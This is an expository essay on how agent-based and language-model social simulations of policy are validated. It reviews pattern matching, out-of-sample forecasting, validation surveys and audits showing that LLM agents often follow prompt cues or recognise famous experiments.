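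Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published a well-known model of cooperation in *Nature* in 2001. Each agent has a tag (a number) and a tolerance, and it helps another agent if the difference between their tags is no greater than its tolerance. High levels of helping evolved, although no agent could expect anything in return. Bruce Edmonds and David Hales rebuilt the model twice, independently, and reported in 2003 that the result depended on the "no greater than" condition. Under that condition, even an agent with zero tolerance has to help anyone with an identical tag, and offspring usually inherit their parent's tag. When they changed the condition to "less than", so that agents could refuse to help their own copies, the cooperation disappeared.

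Rebuilding the Barcelona model might similarly explain why every bankrupt agent ended up homeless under the prison norm, or why the minimum income had so little effect. But it would not show whether the experts were right about fines, because the second program would contain the same rule for fines.

### Matching several patterns at once

In pattern-oriented modelling, a method from ecology, a model must reproduce several different observations with the same rules and settings. Reproducing a population cycle alone is easy, but reproducing the cycle, the age structure and the spatial distribution together is much harder. If a wrong model has a 30% chance of matching any one pattern, and the matches are independent, it has less than a 1% chance of matching four.

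In *Science* in 2005, the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues described a model of natural beech forests in central Europe. Its builders had designed it to reproduce the mosaic of patches at different stages of growth and the vertical layers of foliage typical of each stage. It also gave realistic results for the ages of canopy trees and the locations of very old, large trees, neither of which the builders had considered while building it.

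This method can expose a false label if the patterns distinguish between rival accounts of what a policy does. Suppose an expert believes that fines make people homeless, and city records show that homeless people have more unpaid fines than others. A model in which fines cause people to lose their rooms will reproduce this pattern, but so will a model in which people lose their rooms for other reasons and are then fined for sleeping outside. The dates in the records can distinguish the two models, because in the first the fines come before the loss of the room. Comparing the city with a similar one that issues no fines would also help. If only the second model matches all of these patterns, the expert has probably mistaken a result of homelessness for its cause.

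The modeller still has to choose the patterns, and someone who has seen the output can choose ones the model already reproduces. Two patterns also provide less evidence if they measure nearly the same thing, such as the number of people in debt and the number behind on their rent.

### Predicting data that nobody used

A held-out test with a strict enough margin of error is usually the closest a simulation gets to the severe tests described in the previous section.

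Predicting new data is much harder than fitting existing data. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading exchange-rate models on periods outside the data used to estimate them. The models did no better than assuming that next month's rate would equal this month's, even when Meese and Rogoff used the actual later values of the models' input variables.

A modeller who already has the "held-out" data can also unintentionally spoil the test by revising the model until it passes. Only publishing the prediction before the data exist fully prevents this.

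Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019), in *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy*, knew of no agent-based model that had been predictively reliable. The economist Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published a strong candidate in 2023. Their model represents the Austrian economy with millions of agents, and they took many of its parameters directly from national accounts and business records instead of tuning them. They made forecasts from a series of starting dates and compared them with what happened next. The measure was the root mean square error, which squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so that large misses count for more. (Misses of 1 and 3 points give an error of about 2.2.)

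The agent-based model's errors were competitive with those of two standard tools, a vector autoregression and a DSGE model. A vector autoregression extrapolates from past relationships between a few statistics, such as growth and inflation. A DSGE model, the kind many central banks use, derives the economy's path from the decisions of households and firms that plan ahead.

This is a real achievement, and few agent-based models have faced a test like it. But it is weaker evidence about the agents than it may seem. The later data already existed when Poledna and colleagues built the model, although the forecasts did not use them. A vector autoregression does not represent individual people, so a model can compete with one in forecasting growth and inflation without a correct account of how people behave.

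To test a value label, the model would have to predict a change caused by a policy. A modeller could forecast how many people will lose their homes in the year after a city introduces fines, and compare the forecast's error with that of the fixed-behaviour baseline. If the experts had labelled the fines as harmful and the model correctly predicted no effect, both the forecast and the outcome would be evidence against the label.

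### How often do modellers validate?

Heath and colleagues surveyed 279 articles published between January 1998 and July 2008 that built and analysed an agent-based model. They looked for validation of the concept (the theory and assumptions behind the program) and of the output.

| Validation reported | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Concept only | 17% |
| Output only | 19% |
| Both | 35% |

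Among the models with any validation, 95% had only non-statistical checks, such as expert opinion or a qualitative comparison. Only 15.8% of the articles told readers where to find the complete model, which makes it hard for others to rebuild the models. In ecology, 77.8% of the models had both kinds of validation, compared with 27.9% in social science and 20.3% in economics. Practice was improving, and the overall share with both averaged just under 43% from 2005 to 2008.

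Heath and colleagues recorded whether the authors had done a check, without judging how good it was, so the 35% includes models with weak checks. But *Validation of Computer Simulations from a Kuhnian Perspective* (Arnold, 2018) overstates the problem when it cites the survey as showing that 65% of the models had not been properly validated. More than half of those had undergone one of the two kinds of check.

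Arnold thinks the problem persists because scientists learn mostly by imitating famous examples, and some of the famous examples in social simulation never had a successful empirical test. The best known is Axelrod's 1984 work on how cooperation evolves, in which strategies play a repeated game against each other. In Arnold's view, it had failed empirically by the mid-1990s, yet researchers still cite it as an example of how to do such work. Some in the field have grown tired of the results and call them "Yet Another Agent-Based Model ... Whatever ... Nevermind".

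The literature has grown greatly since the 2009 survey. *Mapping the landscape of individual-based models for respiratory pathogen transmission* (Mhade, Bhosekar and colleagues, 2026) found 855 eligible studies from 2020 to 2024 on respiratory infections alone. *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?* (2025) reviewed 536 agent-based studies of COVID-19 and concluded that the work had advanced quickly but lacked transparency, accessibility and the participation of those affected. According to *[In]Credible Models*, few public administrations have an established process for approving a model before they use it. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* suggests that language-model agents may worsen these problems, because nobody can read their rules.

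### Right for one purpose, used for another

Some unvalidated models have nothing wrong with them. Schelling's chessboard, for instance, did its job without any data from a real city. Like Sargent, Edmonds and ní Aodha argue that people should judge a model by its stated purpose, and they consider agent-based models especially prone to misuse because the method is so flexible. Four purposes matter most here:

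| Purpose | What the model must do | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Anticipate data the modeller doesn't have | Compare repeated forecasts with later outcomes |
| Explanation | Show how a known outcome could have come about | Match the outcome using mechanisms that evidence supports, then look for rival explanations |
| Theoretical exploration | Work out what a set of rules implies in general | Check the code thoroughly and try many settings |
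| Illustration | Make an idea clear through an example | See whether people understand the idea |

A model that passes one of these tests may fail the others. An explanation fitted to known events often predicts badly, because the modeller has also fitted details peculiar to those events. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book for the Club of Rome, used a simulation of population, industry and resources to illustrate how delayed feedback could lead to collapse. The book said that its graphs were not exact predictions, but that the model could already be of some use to decision-makers. Many readers took it as a forecast, and critics attacked it as one.

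Modellers in the Cévennes, in southern France, handled a similar situation better. They had built an agent-based model for role-playing games about pine trees spreading into pastures. Some farmers who played then asked to use it to plan real work on their land. The model was unsuitable for that, so the modellers made a new version with a more detailed map.

Aguilera and colleagues call their Barcelona model a proof of concept, which needs only to show that someone can put anti-poor laws into a simulation and measure the result. The model does show this. They also claim to have provided evidence about discriminatory norms and inequality. For that, the model must serve at least as an explanation, which would require evidence that its mechanisms operate in Barcelona.

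### The cod that were not there

On 2 July 1992 Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, stopped all cod fishing off the northeast coast of Newfoundland and Labrador. Edmonds and ní Aodha report that 30,000 people lost their jobs that day. Through much of the 1980s, official assessments based on mathematical models had shown a growing stock, and investment in the fishery continued. Inshore fishermen kept objecting that the cod were in trouble, but several commissions looked into their concerns and failed to see how serious the problem was. In 1989 the fisheries department revised its models and found that it had overestimated the stock by up to a factor of two. A later review found the data, methods and models so poor that they were essentially useless for managing the fishery.

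Edmonds and ní Aodha cite a study by A. C. Finlayson, who argued that scientists and policymakers had become so committed to the idea of a recovering stock that they read it back into their models. The models were equations that did not represent individual fish or fishermen. Edmonds and ní Aodha worry that agent-based models could do more harm, since they look more lifelike and contain more assumptions.

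The case is also a warning against using simulations to overrule people with local experience. The fishermen's judgement came from outside the model, and they were right. Better data on the fish could have settled the dispute in Newfoundland. A homelessness charity that disagrees with a simulation of its city could be in the same position as the fishermen.

### Looking for ways a policy could go wrong

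Edmonds and ní Aodha suggest that modellers stop trying to predict what a policy will do and look instead for what it could do. They demonstrate this with a simulated sea in which plants, plant-eaters and predators evolve. Once a complex ecosystem had developed, they saved it and ran it forward 20 times at each of several levels of fishing.

The average catch was highest when the fleet tried to take 50 fish per time step, but at every level above 30, at least one of the 20 runs ended with no fish. A manager who chose the level by average catch alone would therefore risk losing the whole stock. Fish numbers rise and fall unpredictably even without fishing, and fishing makes the low points more dangerous. At 40 fish per step, emptying one patch of sea after another affected the number of species differently from taking the same catch evenly, while at 20 the two methods did about equally well.

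Edmonds and ní Aodha do not know whether real ecosystems behave like the simulated one, and they say that the model does not predict the result of any policy. But it raises the possibility of such a collapse, so managers could look for early signs and plan what to do if they saw them.

When applied to value labels, the approach suits policies that experts consider harmless. If a simulation shows that a housing programme could concentrate poor families in a few streets and drain the local schools, the experts can check whether that is happening anywhere. The simulation alone does not refute their judgement, because a flexible enough model can produce a bad outcome for almost any policy. How seriously to take a possible harm depends on the evidence that each step leading to it could happen.

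### The case for building models anyway

Gilbert, Ahrweiler and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Modelling of Public Policy*, are more enthusiastic. They agree precise forecasts are rarely possible but believe much of a model's benefit comes from building it. They think it would be unethical not to use a model when the situation is complex and the costs or risks of a change are high.

Their best example is a model of the rules for taking water from rivers and aquifers in England, a licensing system from the 1960s that the government wanted to reform. Programming a proposed reform meant stating it precisely, which already improved it. The simulated farms, factories and water companies then responded to the new rules in ways that nobody had anticipated, often unwelcome ones, and officials changed the design. None of this required an accurate forecast. A loophole that appears in the simulation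 may be one that a real farmer would find, and closing it usually takes little effort.

They also describe how modellers helped settle a dispute about foot-and-mouth disease. After the 2001 outbreak, the British government banned farmers from moving livestock for 20 days after an animal arrived. Farmers hated the rule. With few data and only a few months, the modellers worked with officials, experts and the industry to build a simple model (not an agent-based one), which one expert called the "collective brain of the group". They found that how quickly the disease was detected mattered much more than the length of the ban, and the government cut the ban to six days.

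Gilbert and colleagues say that missing data should never be an excuse not to model. When there is too little data for a formal comparison, they recommend validation in layers, in which subject experts, modellers and users examine the work at every stage. This seems right for designing a policy, since the aim is to pool what people know. But it is a very poor check on value labels, because it relies on the same experts throughout. CECAN's *Agent-Based Modelling for Evaluation* (2016), a practice note to which Gilbert contributed, says that taking part generates "confidence in, and champions for, the results". This confidence helps a good policy to pass, but people can become just as confident in a model that repeats their mistakes.

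But working together does not always produce agreement. Belfrage, Lorig and Davidsson, in *Making Sense of Collaborative Challenges in Agent-based Modelling for Policy-Making*, reviewed 18 projects and found disputes about nearly everything, including how the agents should behave and what to measure. In a groundwater project in the Chicago area, the simulation showed that the policies the participants favoured would not meet the sustainability goals of their own plan, and many of them united against the model. In a similar case, the group had validated the results together, yet two participants argued that the risk of depletion would have been much lower if the measures had started decades earlier, which did not help the group decide what to do next. Because the model's unfavourable results contradicted people who had helped to build it, they deserved more weight than favourable results would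 have.

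## Do language-model agents act out the situation or repeat their prompts and training data?

In modelling projects, somebody has to write down how the simulated people behave, so participants can argue about what that behaviour should be. LLM agents seem to remove this step, because a language model generates their reactions and neither the modeller nor the experts choose them. If this works, a simulation with LLM agents could check experts' value labels more independently than the Barcelona model did.

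But the modeller's assumptions can re-enter the simulation through the prompt, which may include instructions on how the agents should behave. They can also re-enter through the training data, which may contain the theory behind the study, earlier findings, and the experts' own published opinions of the simulated policies.

### Rules written in English

In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) work through what happens when a modeller replaces a rule with conversation. They start from the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads. In its agent-based version, agent $i$ adopts the product in a given year if

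$$x_1 < p \quad \text{or} \quad x_2 < q\,\frac{n_{i,a}}{n_i}$$

Here $p$ is the influence of the mass media, $q$ is the influence of neighbours, $n_i$ is the number of neighbours the agent has, and $n_{i,a}$ is how many of them have already adopted. The program draws $x_1$ and $x_2$ at random between 0 and 1. With $p = 0.01$, $q = 0.15$ and half the neighbours already using the product, the agent has about an 8% chance of adopting it that year.

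Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing this rule with 100 LLM agents, including Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, a cautious traditionalist. The agents talk once a year. Without instructions they might chat about the weather, so the modeller tells them to discuss the product and stops them after ten rounds. They also need a way to decide whether to adopt it. The modeller could tell them to count the friends who have adopted the product and compare its price with a threshold, but they would then be following the original rule written in English, and their conversations would serve no purpose.

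Even without such an instruction, calling Stony a cautious traditionalist does much to make him a late adopter. Unlike the weight the Bass model gives to neighbours, which anyone can read off, the weight a language model gives to the word "cautious" is hidden.

### Six principles for simulated societies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026 to measure how often this happens. It checks the studies against six principles whose initials spell PIMMUR.

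| Principle | What it requires | Example of a violation | Studies that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | Identical copies of one model, distinguished only by name | 14.6% |
| Interaction | Agents react to what other agents do | Telling a lone agent that ten others chose A | 7.4% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a record of what has happened to them | Agents that only rephrase the last message | 16.5% |
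| Minimal control | The prompt contains only what an agent needs to take part | Telling agents to show confirmation bias | 53.3% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the study is testing | Using the set-up of a famous experiment | 62.3% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on comparisons with data about people | Comparing results only with a mathematical model | 63.9% |

The percentages leave out studies that did not report enough to judge, so the true figures are probably higher. 91.1% of studies broke at least one principle, and only 14 clearly satisfied all six. Among studies of social norms, compliance and sanctions, which come closest to simulated policy, only about one in twelve met the realism principle.

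Minimal control matters most for value labels. To test for it, the auditors imagine deleting a sentence from the prompt. If the simulation would still run but the reported result would probably disappear, that sentence determined the result. Whether an instruction is legitimate therefore depends on the research question. A modeller may tell the agents to be selfish when studying how selfish people share a common resource, but not when studying whether people are selfish.

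The auditors used six recent language models to judge the prompts. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of prompts for excessive steering, but this figure is rough because GPT-5.6-Terra flagged 72% and Gemini-3.7-Flash only 27%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' judgements agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers. The models also tended to flag personality descriptions, which the reviewers considered a legitimate way to make agents differ.

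To test unawareness, the auditors showed the same six models each study's instructions and asked what the study was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. They did best on classic games, and no bargaining study passed the unawareness test. In a pilot with 39 papers and older models, the rate was 50.8%. The auditors conclude that more capable models are less suitable for such experiments. This is plausible, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the pilot used different papers.

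### What happened when the auditors reran five studies

The auditors also repeated five published experiments with the violations removed, and four of the results weakened or changed.

In the first, about fake news, the original prompt told agents that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and to "demonstrate a similar tendency". The share of the 30 agents who believed the false story at the end was 56% with this instruction and 33% without it. The auditors say the effect largely collapsed, but a third of the agents still believed the story, so the instruction accounts for only part of the result.

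Another study tested balance theory, which predicts that people settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In the original, three agents received instructions stating exactly who liked whom, and every model the auditors tried could identify the theory from those instructions. The auditors reran the study with the theory concealed, gave the agents distinct profiles and had them work out the relationships from conversation. The share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. When the auditors made each change separately, concealing the theory lowered the share by 26 percentage points and adding profiles lowered it by 14, while conversation made almost no difference. This is some of the best evidence in the audit that recognising an experiment changes how agents behave.

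In a version of the telephone game, agents stayed close to the original message because the prompt told them to pass it on as accurately as possible. Without that instruction, the message drifted faster. In a study of herd behaviour, agents changed their answers more often when the prompt stated how many others had chosen each option than when they had to infer the majority view from a discussion. But a headcount is a clearer signal than a discussion, and people might also follow it more readily, so this result doesn't show that the agents given a headcount were acting out an experiment they had recognised.

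The fifth result held up. In a study of how social networks grow, each newcomer saw how many friends every member had, and a few members became very popular. When the auditors hid these numbers and had newcomers talk to each member instead, a few members still became very popular, and the distribution of friend counts was statistically indistinguishable from the original.

The auditors chose papers that had released their full code and that violated either minimal control or unawareness, so the results of these studies were more likely than most to change. Four failures out of five therefore do not mean that 80% of the literature would fail.

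### Telling agents what to value

The Barcelona researchers could not build agents hostile to the poor because there was too little psychological research to base them on. A modeller using LLM agents could create that hostility with one sentence in the prompt.

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) put more than five million questions to seven models to test how well one- or two-sentence instructions work. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values, such as power, tradition and benevolence, in a circle where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. One prompt asks the model to imagine being someone who greatly values power and cares about status and control over others.

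Values that conflict in people also conflicted in the models' answers, with a similarity to human data of around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The models also partly reproduced how people's values relate to their behaviour, such as which charities they support. For these relationships, the correlation with human patterns averaged between 0.46 and 0.68, depending on the model.

This shows that a short instruction can produce a coherent character, but not where the coherence comes from. Schwartz published the theory in 1992, and psychologists have written about it extensively since, so a model could be reproducing descriptions from its training data of how someone who values power is supposed to answer. Yehudai and colleagues list the wording of the prompts and the cultures of the human samples among their limitations, but not this possibility.

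A strong instruction can also hide the effect a study is meant to measure. In one experiment in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) had a scripted character either do the agent a favour or not, and then make a burdensome request. Agents described as warm and cooperative always agreed, and agents described as sceptical and independent-minded almost never did. The favour made no difference in either group, so the experiment measured only the effect of the descriptions.

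The same could happen with a policy. Suppose a modeller tells simulated landlords to distrust poor tenants and then finds that a rent subsidy fails because the landlords turn poor tenants away, a harm that came from the prompt. The instruction matters less if the modeller compares two policies under identical landlords, because the prejudice is then the same in both runs. But if the landlords refuse every poor tenant under both policies, the comparison will show no difference, just as the favour made no difference.

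### A society that agrees on a letter

A modeller can delete a sentence from a prompt but usually cannot remove anything from a language model's training data. The best-documented argument about this concerns a study that did not involve policy.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had LLM agents play the naming game, which researchers use to study how groups form conventions. In the standard version, 24 agents meet in random pairs. Each picks a letter from a list of ten, and both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five encounters, and the prompt never mentions a wider population. The researchers shuffled the list for every agent at every encounter, so a shared preference for the first letter could not explain agreement.

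With each of the four models they tried, the whole population settled on one letter. The researchers reported two further results:

- Groups developed preferences that individuals lacked. Given only Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time at their first encounter, which is statistically no preference. By the third encounter they chose it 56.3% of the time, and M was the likelier winner.
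- A committed minority that always played another letter could overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Flint Ashery and colleagues studied how groups of AI systems behave, and they say they do not treat the agents as stand-ins for people.

### Emergence or data leakage?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised an objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. Data leakage here means that a model's training data already contain the findings or scenarios that the simulation is supposed to produce.

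After two agents match, the program drops the other letters from their lists, which makes another match on the same letter more likely. Barrie and Törnberg consider it trivial that the agents then pick that letter again.

The models may also recognise the game. Barrie and Törnberg described it to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Agents could therefore be behaving as people would or reproducing what they have read about such games, and the published results fit both explanations. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that leakage from training data explains the results better, but showing that models recognise the game isn't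 enough to establish that.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. Their main arguments were:

1. Dropping the other letters is a standard part of the naming game, and it acts only on pairs. Different pairs first agree on different letters, so sticking with an early success can get in the way of general agreement.
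2. The models misread the situation. When the researchers asked whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, every answer from every model was one opponent. A model that was recalling research on the naming game would presumably have mentioned a population.
3. All the letters are equally good, so knowing the game does not tell an agent which one will win.
4. Agents following a memorised script would stick to the established letter, yet committed minorities overturned it. One Llama 3.1 population even abandoned its convention with no minority present.
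5. The group preference for M appeared in agents with no detectable preference of their own, and such preferences varied between models.
6. A model can recognise a game and still respond to the prompt as written. The researchers concede that this is difficult to test conclusively.

They also concede that leakage may spoil some experiments. In informal trials with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, most models generated text attributing their choices to the existing literature.

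The reply convincingly rebuts the idea that the models replayed a known result. Human experiments put the critical minority at about 25%, and agents copying that finding would not have produced critical minorities ranging from 2% to 67%. The second argument is weaker, because two-player coordination games are in any game theory textbook. The agents may well have learned from such texts to repeat a success and switch after a failure, which is what they nearly always did in the early encounters that the researchers examined. So both sides could be partly right, with the individual strategy coming from the training data and the group's behaviour from the encounters. In a policy simulation, though, the modeller usually most needs to get the individual reaction right.

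### Telling the two explanations apart

Asking a model whether it recognises an experiment shows what it knows, but not whether the knowledge affects its behaviour. Changing the experiment can show more:

| Change | If agents respond to the situation | If agents repeat what they have read |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the payoffs of a famous game | Behaviour follows the new payoffs | The famous result persists |
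| Keep the structure but invent the content | The effect stays about the same | The effect shrinks |
| Give the experiment the wrong name | Behaviour fits the task | Behaviour fits the name |

Bin Tareaf (2026) made several such changes in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, using twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the ordinary ultimatum game, refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing, but people often refuse offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that refusing earned the second player 40 points out of 100. A player trying to earn the most points should then refuse any offer below 40.

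Only one of the twelve models did this consistently. Another, Qwen3-32B, refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although refusing would have earned more. Its cut-off is close to the human one and looks memorised. But Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points in place of a guaranteed 40. This fits neither the payoffs nor the human pattern, which suggests that an agent can fail to act out the situation without repeating anything in particular.

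A model's ability to name the game did not predict how it behaved. Barrie and Törnberg's questions and the audit's recognition rate therefore show that leakage is possible in a study, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it affected the result.

Bin Tareaf's work also shows how easily a researcher can mistake an effect of the prompt for leakage. In a version of the naming game, all the agents saw the names in the same order, and several models agreed on the first name in the list from the first encounter. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that they were retrieving a convention from memory. When each agent got its own order, five of the fastest models took 75 to 129 encounters to agree, up from 50, the earliest point at which the program could detect agreement. The agents now had to negotiate, but they still settled on the same name, so they shared a preference for it.

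Famous models are a poor test of whether LLM agents act out a situation or repeat their training data, because that data probably includes descriptions of the models and their results. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes running classic simulations, including Schelling's model of segregation, once with the original rules and once with LLM agents making the decisions. The known results are a convenient benchmark, but a match doesn't show that the agents would produce the right pattern in a city nobody has written about.

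Examining a language model's internal activity could eventually help show whether agents are repeating their training data. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) studies agents playing a lottery and the ultimatum game, using sparse autoencoders to break this activity into more interpretable features. If features related to famous experiments were active whenever an agent made its choice, and suppressing them changed the choice, this would be fairly direct evidence of leakage from the training data.

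### When naming the experiment creates the effect

The favour experiment belongs to a larger study of 41,904 trials in which Bose tried to separate recognition from behaviour. Each classic psychology experiment had a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. Bose also gave agents an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one, or none.

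Four of the experiments measured these effects:

- conformity, or giving an obviously wrong answer because everyone else does;
- framing, or preferring a safe option more when the choice is about gains than when it is about losses;
- anchoring, or letting an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it;
- sunk cost, or continuing a bad project because of the money already spent.

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without a personality description. In each row, 0 means no effect.

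| Effect | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conformity task, the model's output sometimes included the correct answer followed by a statement that it was going along with the group. But two Llama models hardly conformed whether or not the prompt named the experiment, so not all language models behave this way.

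The framing effect was stronger with invented content, so the model was not simply recalling the textbook figures. But it may have learned that people in framing experiments generally treat gains and losses differently. An effect that persists with invented content, as in the second row of the earlier list of changes, can therefore still come from the training data.

Anchoring on an arbitrary number depended on whether the model had already learned the answer. If it had, the number did not affect its response, but when the quantity was invented, the model practically copied the number. Bose points out that this copying may be sensible, because the number was then the only information available.

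A fifth experiment asked agents to divide points between members of their own group and another group, and the model sometimes refused. Naming the experiment raised the refusal rate from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups had real-sounding names, but lowered it from 19.4% to 10.0% when the groups were openly fictional. In simulations of discrimination, such refusals could make a harmful policy look harmless, for example if a simulated landlord refuses to treat poor applicants differently.

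Bose acknowledges several limitations. The study did not include mislabelled tasks, such as a conformity task called an anchoring study, which would show whether the model responds to the name or the task. It also did not test whether cues in an unnamed task are enough to trigger the effect. A name like "Asch conformity experiment" may work as an instruction to conform. Only the conformity experiment used more than one model, each version of a task used a single fixed scenario, and nobody can verify that the invented content resembles nothing in the training data.

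### When the model has read the experts

The agents in the Barcelona program never use the value labels, but LLM agents might. If the prompt calls a rule discriminatory, simulated claimants may act humiliated and give up, and simulated officials may become curt, which may worsen the measured outcome. Deleting the word would remove the most obvious cue, but the model may still recognise the policy from its name or details.

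Charities and researchers have for years criticised hostels that admit only sober people. A simulated homeless man who hears about such a rule might turn away at once because people in his position do so in the texts the model learned from. Nobody in the simulation has refused him a bed, and he has neither had a bad experience at the hostel nor heard of one. The program then records one more person sleeping outside, and the experts' label appears to have passed a test, even though no social process in the simulation produced the harm.

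Training data add to the dependence share $c$ in the earlier calculation. An ordinary model can usually copy the experts' labels only if the experts have talked to the modeller, but LLM agents can pick them up from the experts' publications. The training data of a recent enough model may even include Aguilera and colleagues' paper, labels included.

Agents may copy views from their training data that differ from the experts'. If the experts judge a policy to be bad but most of the training text about it comes from supporters, the agents may cope with it cheerfully. That disagreement with the experts would be no more independent than agreement. The earlier result, that disagreement keeps its full weight however much the simulation copies, doesn't apply here because it assumed that any copying was from the expert's label.

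Such a simulation may still contain some evidence. Training data can include interviews with people who have slept rough, court records and evaluations of real programmes, as well as opinions. A model that combined these well could, like Parker's reliable simulation, give a city council information it did not have. But the council can't tell from the agents' behaviour whether that behaviour reflects a hundred interviews or one widely repeated press release.

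Rewriting the policy can help show whether agents are responding to the situation or repeating their prompts and training data. The modeller could describe the hostel's rule without its usual name, or keep the familiar description but let everyone in without telling the agents. If agents still stay away after their neighbours have slept there without trouble, they are reacting to the rule's reputation. Real people do that too, so the modeller would need to know whether homeless people in the city have heard of the rule.

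Another option is to use a model whose training data cannot include the experts' writing. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests language models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, which should contain no information about experiments that psychologists devised later. This could work well for the naming game. For housing policy it would create another problem, because historical texts also contain nothing about today's shelters, benefits or rents, and the model would reflect the ideas about the poor in those texts.

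## How do language-model simulations fare against human data and small design changes?

An agent that only repeats its training text could still be a useful stand-in for a person if people behave as that text describes. Comparing simulations with human data tests whether they do, but doesn't show where the agents' behaviour comes from. The results so far are mixed. Language models can often predict the direction of an experiment's effect, but simulated participants are poor at reproducing the relative sizes of effects. Rewriting an agent's description as a bullet list can also change how a simulated group behaves.

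### How 35 studies checked their simulations

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* is a systematic review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg, one of the critics of the naming-game study. It covers 35 studies that aim to reproduce human social behaviour with interacting LLM agents. The search dates from March 2025, so the review leaves out later work, and one person did all the classifying.

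Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective checks, and 22 used them as their main method. In some, researchers, experts or paid online workers judged whether the agents seemed believable. Others relied on the simulation's resemblance to something well known. In one simulated epidemic, for instance, agents stayed at home or quarantined themselves, broadly as people did during COVID-19.

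At least five studies used a language model for some of the judging. In one, GPT-4 had to distinguish AI-generated responses from human ones, although earlier research suggested that language models may be unreliable at this. Larooij and Törnberg consider the practice circular. If the judge and the agents were trained on the same texts, the judge will tend to rate the agents' mistakes as plausible.

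About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside data, which is progress over older agent-based models, according to the review. But researchers often compared something easy to measure instead of what the model was meant to study. For example, testing whether simulated posts read like real ones does little to validate a simulation of how a ranking algorithm changes behaviour on social media. Similarly, a simulated conversation at a benefits office could read like a real transcript without helping to estimate how many claimants give up.

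Most of the studies also relied on a single run, even though the same prompt can produce different behaviour each time. Cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg estimate the cost of a simulation with 100 agents and 100 steps, in which each agent interacts ten times per step. At June 2025 prices, a run cost about $5 with a very cheap model and $100 with a better one. Testing ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repetitions of each combination, takes 1,000 runs, or about $5,000 with the cheap model and $100,000 with the better one. (The review gives half a million dollars for the better model, apparently by mistake.) But ten runs with the cheap model would have cost only about $50, so cost is a poor reason to do only one.

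The review concludes that language models may make the old validation problem worse. Their agents have no readable rules for a critic to dispute, and the models often exaggerate stereotypes of the groups they imitate. The models can also become erratic in situations unlike their training data, which a new policy may create.

LLM agents are also too opaque to explain a social process as clearly as Schelling's chessboard model does, and they cannot replace data without better validation. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that these agents may be most useful for developing ideas at an early stage.

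### The case for simulated people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic. In the largest test they cite, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.91 after adjustment for measurement error. (Anthis and colleagues describe this as 91% of the variation, but squaring the correlation gives about 83%.) Laypeople's predictions reached 0.84. Experts, who forecast results for only some of the studies, did about as well as GPT-4.

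This is a strong result, especially for a model from 2023. But the laypeople's score suggests that most of the effects were fairly easy to predict, and Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well GPT-4 did on the ones people found hard. They also prompted GPT-4 to predict how people would respond, so they tested it as a forecaster rather than as a simulated society.

Another team, led by Joon Sung Park, interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and built an agent from each transcript. The agents predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if participants repeated 80% of their answers, the agents would get 68% right.

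Anthis and colleagues think researchers can overcome the remaining problems, one of which is that the models' answers lack diversity. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for choosing exactly one below the opponent. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, while language models almost always chose 19 or 20. Another problem is that companies train their models to be agreeable and unprejudiced, which can make them worse at imitating disagreeable and prejudiced people.

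They recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration. They consider large-scale policy experiments among the most difficult uses because nobody can run the human version for comparison, though researchers could test parts of such a simulation on people.

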